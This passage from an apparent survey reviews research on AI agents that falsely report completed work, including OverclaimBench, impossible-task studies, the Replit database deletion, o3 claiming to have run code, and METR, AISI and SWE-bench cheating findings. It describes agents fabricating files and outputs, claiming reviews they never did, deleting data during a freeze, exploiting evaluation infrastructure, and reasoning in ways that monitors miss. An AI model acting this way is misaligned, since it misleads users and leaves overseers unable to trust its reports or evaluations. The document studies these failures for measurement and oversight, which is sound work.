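To test the judge, the researchers had it label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. It gave the same label all eight times for 91% of the runs, and most disagreements were over whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim. The judge was therefore consistent, but this test doesn't show that its labels were correct.

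The rates come from five long, tedious review tasks, so they don't establish how often agents overclaim in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they chose large collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### Why the finished review is poor evidence

In most of the benchmarks described so far, the agent's work changes the environment, so a state check can look for the change. Here the agent produces only a brief. A program could confirm that the brief exists and has the right length, but the final files don't record which other files the agent read.

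The action log is better evidence of whether an agent read everything than the defects it found, because the harness records what each tool call returned. Each collection contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone has switched off, and the program could check whether the agent reported them. But GPT-5.6-sol found all three faulty proofs in the run where it saw only 57% of the lines, so its brief would have passed that check despite claiming that it had read everything. Agents that touched every file also still missed 32.4% of the planted defects.

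Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. Agents that didn't mention the gap in their review missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects are hard to spot. So a false claim leaves the user without a warning to look further, but it does not cause the agent to miss defects.

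The log can show that text reached the model, but not that the model checked it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, without noting the change, and then found nothing wrong. It also reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. A log would confirm that the model read the file, but a reader would have to compare the report with the proof to see that the claim about justification was false.

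### Making agents delegate

In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues tested whether handing parts of a review to subagents makes it easier to cover everything. They required subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
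| Incomplete runs, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 31% |

The last two rows show that users received fewer misleading reports overall with delegation, because it prevented many incomplete reviews. But when a gap remained, agents were less likely to disclose it. Nearly all of the drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, because the GPT models disclosed very few gaps in either condition.

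One possible reason is that a main agent relying on its subagents' summaries may not know that one of them skipped a file, but the experiment does not test this. The samples are also small for some models. Claude Opus 5, for example, had only six incomplete reviews when it had to delegate.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Agents in OverclaimBench could always have finished the reading. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents tasks they could not complete and checked whether they said so. They wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics, and tested 11 models, most released in 2025.

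They define deception with a function Φ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If g is the user's goal, R the final report and τ the full record of the run, an agent deceives when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since both values are 0 or 1, this happens only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition requires neither intent to deceive nor a false sentence. A GPT-5 judge applied it by answering simple questions, such as whether the agent had mentioned that it could not open the file.

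| What went wrong | What counted as deceptive | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Not mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the needed information | Not mentioning it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no tool for downloading a document | Not mentioning the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
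| The document to download did not exist | Not mentioning the failed download | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

(The averages are means of the 11 models' rates.)

In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the real one. They did this in about 22% of runs when the download tool was missing and about 45% when the document did not exist. A state check that only looked for a file with the right name would pass these runs, but the action log shows that no download took place. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but when the document did not exist, it always labelled the file as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

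Small changes to the request greatly affected the rates. Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an unhelpful file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of runs in which the model hid the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. This weakens the original figures somewhat, because the test partly measures whether an agent told to reply with only a letter will break that format to disclose a problem. In a separate test, telling the three models not to guess and to report anything unusual cut their rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

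How truthfully an agent reports can also depend on how clearly a tool signals failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied, repeated garbled output as though it were the value, or blamed an invented restriction. None of the answers was dishonest when the tool returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to write OK or FAILED before its answer cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%.

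The broken tools in the experiment by Guo and colleagues also returned error messages, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention the unreadable file in half of its runs. A fictional bank balance has only one source, but an agent that cannot read a report can still produce an answer by searching the web or picking a plausible option. This may explain why a clear error message was enough to get a truthful answer in the bank balance test but not in this one.

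### Small repositories and low rates

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a cheaper experiment that found much less false reporting. Each agent got a one-line instruction and a small repository that allowed both a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished. A program then compared what the agent changed on disk with what it said, using counts and fixed lists of phrases. Parikh tested 14 combinations of model and harness on six scenarios, three times each.

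Twelve of each combination's 18 runs gave the agent work to do. In those runs, Codex and Gemini CLI twice took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while most combinations never did. Parikh also compared final messages with the command log to find agents that said tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did.

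In the other six runs, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 always pointed out the contradiction, while Codex always complied without mentioning it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another harness, so the behaviour depends partly on the software around the model.

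With only 12 runs, an agent that falsely reports a shortcut as finished work a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing so. A fixed list of phrases can also miss false claims worded in unexpected ways. But chance alone can't explain the gap between "rare" and OverclaimBench's 80.4%. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers asked for and what they counted.

| Study | Task | What counted | Out of | Rate |
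|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Review 100 to 519 files | Omission or explicit overclaim | Incomplete runs | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | Explicit overclaim | All runs | 35.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Use a file that will not open | Not mentioning the failure | All runs | 62.5% |
| Parikh | Small job in a small repository | Shortcut reported as finished work | All work runs | 0% for most agents |

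Finishing one of Parikh's jobs properly takes little effort, so a false report saves the agent little. But an agent that falsely claims, in one sentence, to have read 240 proofs saves a great deal of effort. Every agent in OverclaimBench also gets a question about the scope of its review, so each incomplete run can produce a false answer. The benchmark's headline figure of 80.4% misleading reports leaves out the 366 runs that touched every file. Including them lowers the share to 54.6%.

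*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models in different harnesses, reviews the 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that Kimi K3 failed in one harness. Thirty-five of these runs ended with a report, and all 35 reports said that the agent had verified every requirement. That is 100% of the reports but 78% of the failures, so the rate depends on which runs are counted. Many of these statements may not be overclaims, because the agent had no access to the official tests and relied on its own checks. Advani's false successes have the same ambiguity, since they depend on the final state and not on the log.

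### Reports from agents that build agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that distinguishes failing at a job from reporting it falsely. In the paper's benchmark, one coding agent (the builder) creates or improves another agent to a customer's specification, and the researchers test the result on cases the builder has not seen. The work was mostly poor, with an average score of 11.2 out of 100 when builders had to create an agent from scratch.

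The researchers compared each builder's final report with the actions in its log, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They counted a report as contradicted only if those records showed it was false. Failing the unseen cases did not count as a contradiction, because the builder had no access to those results when it wrote the report.

| | Creating an agent | Improving an agent |
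|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial work or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

The records contradicted 9 of 61 reports (15%), or 9 of the 40 that claimed completion (23%). If the completion claims were judged by results instead, far more of them would look false. Only three of the 50 newly created agents scored above 50, so at least 20 of the 23 completion claims in that group were made about agents that scored 50 or less. Most of those builders were wrong about how good their work was but had not misstated what they had done.

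The faults were clearer in the contradicted reports. GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 said that its research agent was complete and validated, with all citations working. Feedback one round earlier had shown a score of 5 on both practice cases and no matching citations.

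Some of the agents that the builders delivered also made false claims. Wang and colleagues examined 33 runs in which a builder had added features to an existing agent. In 13 of them, the modified agent reported an outcome that its own logs or the environment's state contradicted. One agent reported that it had applied a set of changes exactly once, but the environment recorded no changes and a required file was still missing. A state check can refute this claim directly because it is about the environment's state. The researchers needed the log to check a different claim, that a final program had run.

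### A summary is not a sworn statement

One could object that this holds agents to the wrong standard, because leaving something out of a closing message is a matter of style. The message is a summary, every summary leaves things out, and a busy user may not want a list of unread files.

OverclaimBench can test the objection because its judge labels omissions separately. Even without counting omissions, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 accessed only one of 240 proofs but said it had read all 240 in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so rounding up from a nearly complete review does not explain most of the false claims.

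The ranking of models changes if omissions are not counted as misleading. When they are counted, Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0%. Excluding them leaves its rate unchanged, because all of its misleading reports were explicit overclaims. Grok-4.6's rate falls from 75.6% to 9.8%, the lowest of the 12 models, because most of its misleading reports only omitted the gap.

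The objection is stronger for some of the omissions. In a security audit, GPT-5.6-terra listed the parts of the service it had covered and did not mention 25 files it had never opened. It did not claim to have read them, and whether the list misleads depends on what the reader assumes. The objection also applies to much of what Guo and colleagues measured, since their main rates count silence and false statements together. It hardly applies to the AgentSWE audit, which counts only statements that the records contradict.

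Agents sometimes leave something out because nobody asked about it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned their special-casing in 52 runs. When asked afterwards for a final report, the agents disclosed it in all 55 special-casing runs, including three by Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents in OverclaimBench were asked how they had scoped their reviews, so their omissions are harder to excuse as brevity. Even when asked, agents gave a false answer in 409 runs.

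## False completion claims in everyday use

Researchers designed the tasks in the previous two sections to invite shortcuts or false reports, so the rates measured there may not apply to ordinary work. Some developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents, which show what the agents reported on real work. These sessions rarely come with a state check, so researchers have to rely on the developer's reaction or compare the agent's report with the record of its work.

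### Claims that developers challenged

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Most come from chat histories that developers saved with a tool called SpecStory and added to their public repositories. The other 5,785 come from SWE-chat, a dataset of command-line sessions whose developers agreed to public logging.

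The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may only make sense in light of an earlier instruction. It returned each episode with quotations from the conversation. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. In over a third of the discarded episodes, the agent was blamed for not doing something that it might have done outside the chat log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93% as genuine.

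In 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode can count in more than one category.

In one episode, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address, in effect a small state check, and got an error because the database had no column to store it.

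The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions. At most 17.7% of sessions contain any of the 3,640 episodes, and the share is lower if some sessions contain several.

The share of episodes that involve inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. Both trends could occur even if agents were making fewer inaccurate reports. Suppose 1,000 messages once produced 100 episodes, 20 of which involved inaccurate reports, and now produce 60 episodes, 15 of which do. The share would have risen from 20% to 25% even though the number of episodes involving inaccurate reports fell.

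The growth may also partly reflect a change in the mix of sessions. Inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in code editors, and the command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. There is therefore only weak evidence that inaccurate reports are becoming a larger share of episodes.

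Agents rarely corrected themselves without prompting. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases and without prompting in 2.99%. The method probably undercounts self-correction, because developers have nothing to object to when an agent catches its own mistake early.

### Checking reports that nobody had questioned

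Developers do not object to false reports they believe, so a search for objections misses those reports. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling reports at random. They drew 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one complete work report from each where possible. After removing reports that were out of scope or could not be classified, they had 435 left. They then compared each report's claims with the records of the work.

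They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Most individual claims were faithful, however. FaithDetector was tested on 2,356 claims from nearly the same reports, and its results imply that about 480 of them, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

"Unfaithful" covers errors of very different importance, from a wrong file count to a false statement that a fix is running in production. As in the FaithDetector experiment, it also covers claims that go beyond the records. The 37.24% is therefore not a rate of failed tasks, or even of false claims that a task is finished.

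### What the claims got wrong

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted the 339 claims they could classify into four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
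| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to an older version |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.)

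In one case of overstated success, a user's server reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent examined the routine and found that it discarded every SQL database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had added the calls, as it reported, but they created no tables.

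A state check that started the server and looked for the tables would have caught this. Other cases need a more specific check. The agent that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests, so running those tests again on its local copy would not have exposed the problem. The check would have had to examine the pull request that the user wanted updated. In the deployment case, the service was healthy, so the check would have had to identify which version was running.

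The to-do case is different because the agent had created the four required files. A check of those files would pass, and only comparing them with the agent's report would reveal the error. A state check also cannot easily assess a faulty explanation, since a repair can work even if the agent is wrong about why it works.

The proportions in the table may not hold for false claims in general. Users are more likely to notice that a feature does not work than that an explanation is wrong, which would inflate the share of overstated success. The researchers also left out 56 admitted claims because they could not tell from the records what had happened.

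### What it costs to put a false report right

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. A tenth of cases took more than about 32 minutes. The recorded time includes only periods when the agent was responding or running tools, not the time users spent reading, testing and writing their objections.

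Yang and colleagues also labelled 40.28% of user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in a sample from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% when they excluded each user's first challenge.

False reports do not account for all of the recorded time and dissatisfaction. The time includes finishing or repairing the work, and the agent that pushed to the wrong repository would have needed to push again even if it had reported the problem at once. Some of the dissatisfaction is surely about software that still does not work. To isolate the effect of the false claims, a study would have to compare these cases with similar failures that the agent reported honestly, and this one has no such comparison group.

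### False claims that nobody noticed

The two studies' main percentages look comparable but answer different questions.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes with an inaccurate report | 16,118 episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% |
| Tang and colleagues, recalculated | Sessions with such an episode | 20,574 sessions | At most 17.7% |
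| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Yang and colleagues, recalculated | Unfaithful claims | 2,356 claims that the records could settle | About 20% |

The second and third rows are the most comparable, because Yang and colleagues took only one report per session. They found unfaithful claims in over a third of those reports, whereas developers visibly objected to a report in fewer than a fifth of sessions. This suggests that many false claims pass without comment. But part of the gap must have other causes, since the studies drew on different mixes of sessions and a developer may notice a miscounted list and not bother to mention it.

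A developer can also notice a false claim and fix the code without mentioning it in the chat. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases by design, because a chat log does not show what developers think or what they do elsewhere. They warn that this misses some kinds of problem more than others, since people tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but may quietly repair a small bug.

The random sample reveals some false claims that nobody noticed, but only if the records contradict or fail to support them. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original environments and run the code, so if an agent ran a sensible test, saw it pass and reported that the feature worked, the report could look faithful even though the feature broke in use. The total of 435 also includes reports with claims that the researchers could not settle, so the 37.24% may be too low for this sample.

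Both datasets also depend on developers who agreed to publish their logs, and neither represents private company work. SWE-chat may miss some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons an agent's work may never save a log of it.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted his production database anyway, and Lemkin accused it of trying to cover up the deletion with fabricated reports and user data.

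In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He later reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed.

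Trying the rollback recovered the database, which disproved the claim that recovery was impossible. The chat history, which Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin kept and posted, showed what the agent had told him. Replit's description of its rollback feature was less conclusive. The passage quoted by The Stack says that a rollback includes database changes, but also that it affects the "development environment", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a production database.

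This was a false report of failure, the opposite of a false claim of completion. It could have done more harm than the usual false claim, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. A state check comparing the database before and after the run would have caught the deletion but not the false statement about recovery, which somebody could test only by attempting the recovery.

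The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Many news reports repeated this as a confession. It is better treated as one more statement by the agent, since a model asked to explain a disaster can give plausible motives whether or not they are true. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but do not make its reports more accurate.

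### Code that o3 could not have run

Lemkin could check the agent's claim against a database. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run computer code during a conversation. The researchers knew these claims were false because they had given the model no tools, so it could not run code.

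In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model supplied a long number. When questioned, it claimed to have tested the number with a Python program, and it showed what looked like the program's output. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying error and claimed that the original prime had been lost. It still did not admit that it had run no program.

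The model had no tools available in the conversation, so its every claim to have run code was false. A check of the arithmetic showed that its answer was also wrong, but that alone would not prove the model had lied about running a program, since a real program can have a bug. A reader with only the text of the conversation could easily have taken the invented output for a real result.

This was a deliberate test of a chat model before its release, so it gives no rate for everyday coding.

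### What OpenAI measures in its own models

Model developers can see far more everyday use than outside researchers can, and they publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mainly uses deployment simulation, in which OpenAI takes stored conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then labels the new replies for various kinds of misconduct.

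For ChatGPT conversations, this method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. About one in ten categories with no real change would therefore be expected to look significant. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from the rates in that model's real conversations by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of this error, but the 30% is still a rough estimate.

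Coding sessions are harder to replay because the agent's commands would change real files and services. OpenAI therefore has another model predict what each tool would return, using a copy of the original code as a reference. To test how realistic these simulations were, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from a pair. It picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Simulation still limits the measurement of false claims, because when an agent reports that its tests passed, the test result may itself be a prediction.

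A monitor reads the final turn of each simulated coding session, including the model's reasoning, and rates the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 4. Most of the misconduct OpenAI finds is low-severity, and it gives "overclaiming success" as an example. Its published comparison focuses on level 3, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 at that level, but users can learn little from this about how often the model falsely reports that a job is finished.

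The same problem affects the results for the next model. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model could receive fewer of these flags while overclaiming just as often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does cover deception of users separately, with one coding test and another test in which the search tool is broken.

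A false claim can survive a check of the result, as in one incident from OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When a user challenged this, the model found that the script had been given the known answer and had never derived it from the integral. A program that compared the script's output with the right answer would have passed it, so somebody had to read the script to see that there was no calculation.

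OpenAI also found that a monitor can miss false reports if it reads only the model's reasoning and not its final answer. In tests with impossible coding tasks or broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned that it should be open about the problem, then gave a final answer that presented unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes, which a monitor can catch from the reasoning alone.

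Hidden failures may be more common in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, but the evidence is second-hand. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests showed the model was "twice as likely to hide coding failures". Owen points out that the headline omits what the model was compared with. The starting rate also matters, since a rise from 1% to 2% would affect a developer much less than one from 30% to 60%.

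## Forbidden shortcuts seen in capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, a shortcut that passes the state check makes the model look more capable than it is, so some evaluators also read the transcripts. The experiments on special-casing and test editing deliberately gave agents opportunities to cheat. In most of the evaluations below, agents found shortcuts that nobody had meant to leave open.

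### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon does not measure how long the agent can keep running.

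METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the capability estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating runs.

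| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

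The estimates differ so much partly because METR has few very long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more. In an invented example with β fixed at 0.6, a model that passes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours, while one that passes 85% has a horizon of about 290 hours. Relabelling a few runs on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

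METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest counts cheating runs as failures, so it depends on METR having found the cheating, and the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly. The highest counts those runs as successes, although the model did not do the work. The middle figure excludes them, which leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art.

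METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

*Multi-step SWE* lists METR among the groups that had already reported reward hacking in frontier models in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes long runs that looked successful until reviewers found that the agent had cheated.

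### Cheating in cyber evaluations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. A program can check the string but not how the model got it. A model that gets the flag from the evaluation software would submit the same answer as one that breaks into the intended target.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as doing something outside the task's scope or explicitly against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. The tasks require hacking, so a model may attack the target but not the machine that hosts the evaluation. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive anyone.

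A model judge read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found. Since the judge can still miss cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. These rates include failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Every model attempted to cheat in some of its runs. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference between models to how their developers trained them. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. When a configuration error made one task impossible, one model tried so persistently to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

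When AISI asked the models about these shortcuts, the models did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Models that admitted to a shortcut often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. An evaluator who relied on the models' accounts would therefore miss much of the cheating.

The models' reasoning was not enough to identify cheating either, because models often cheated without discussing it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions in question. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

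AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for all of its published capability results. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but this assurance covers only cheating that the reviewers could recognise.

### Fixes copied from a repository's future

Git, which most software projects use to track changes, keeps a project's history alongside its code. Some SWE-bench containers included history from after the bug was fixed, so an agent asked to fix that bug could copy the existing fix and pass the tests.

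Members of the SWE-bench team called this "simply a classic bug" on Hacker News. They had written code to remove later history, found it insufficient, and patched it. One of them suggested that nobody had noticed earlier because only recent models seemed to be affected.

The same problem appeared in the results of IQuest-Coder, a coding model from IQuestLab. IQuestLab had published the model's SWE-bench Verified transcripts, and readers found that the model had looked up later commits containing the fixes. In another discussion on Hacker News, a commenter assumed that IQuestLab had made an honest mistake, because it had published the evidence itself.

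SWE-bench Pro had the fault too. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, marked more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed from each of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as "CHEATED". An account of a Datacurve talk by AI Engineer (2026) puts the rate of attempts to recover a fix from the history at 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models. The account does not give exact denominators, and its higher figures for Opus may be shares of passing runs rather than of all runs.

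Agents can copy more fixes from the public web than from the repository. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8. A model judge read each problem and transcript without knowing whether the run had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the repository's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

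Removing the history does not remove every copy of the answer. *Maco-RL* (2026), a November report on training agents, describes models that recovered the required code from build files and duplicate source folders, so the researchers deleted those as well. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, says that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree. After removing the leaked history, Poolside used a model judge and manual review to check its runs and found no significant reward hacking.

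### Is reading the history cheating?

Developers routinely read a project's history to find out why a line of code exists. If someone has already fixed a bug in a later version, copying that fix is often better than writing a new one. On this view, the agent did sensible engineering and the benchmark's designers made the mistake. Jain partly agrees, noting that some evaluations test how well an agent uses the context of a real codebase, in which case broad access may be part of the task.

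An agent that copies a fix from a later commit has a good defence if its instructions did not rule out looking there. Its score is still not valid, because a developer with a new bug has no later commit to copy.

*The Verification Horizon* treats it as a forbidden shortcut to use a repository's history to reconstruct a future fix "rather than deriving it from the current codebase". But the evidence it lists includes history searches that an honest developer might also run. A reviewer therefore has to check what the agent found and what it did next, not just whether it opened the history.

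Evaluators also differ in how much commit history they remove. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that its containers drop everything after the date of the original issue and have no network access. The agent can still use the older history, as a developer would. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the entire history until scoring and blocks GitHub, but warns that these fixes may not be complete. Epoch AI's approach keeps the task closer to a developer's normal work, provided that the later commits are really gone.

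*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) blocked network access while the agents worked. A few agents that could not download a software package forged one outside their patch, which is much harder to defend as normal engineering. Their work passed in the container they had used but failed in a clean one, which lacked the forged package. Regrading in a clean container cannot catch a forgery inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches and scan the transcripts.

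### Whether to score a shortcut as a failure

METR's usual rule makes sense for a user who has forbidden a shortcut, because an agent that takes it has not done what the user asked. But the rule may underestimate ability, since an agent that copied an answer might have been able to work it out. Two groups tested this by blocking the shortcut and rerunning the tasks.

| | If copied work fails | If copied work passes | Result with the shortcut blocked |
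|---|---|---|---|
| Jain: Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | About 32% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Dan and colleagues: 351 solved tasks with copied solutions | 0 | 351 | 237 |

The 32% is what remains of the 87.1% after removing the 63% of passes that retrieved the fix. In both cases, the agent could also solve most of the copied tasks without copying. The share was 68% for Dan and colleagues and about 74% based on Jain's figures. The real shares may be higher, because blocking the web can also cut an agent off from documentation it would use legitimately.

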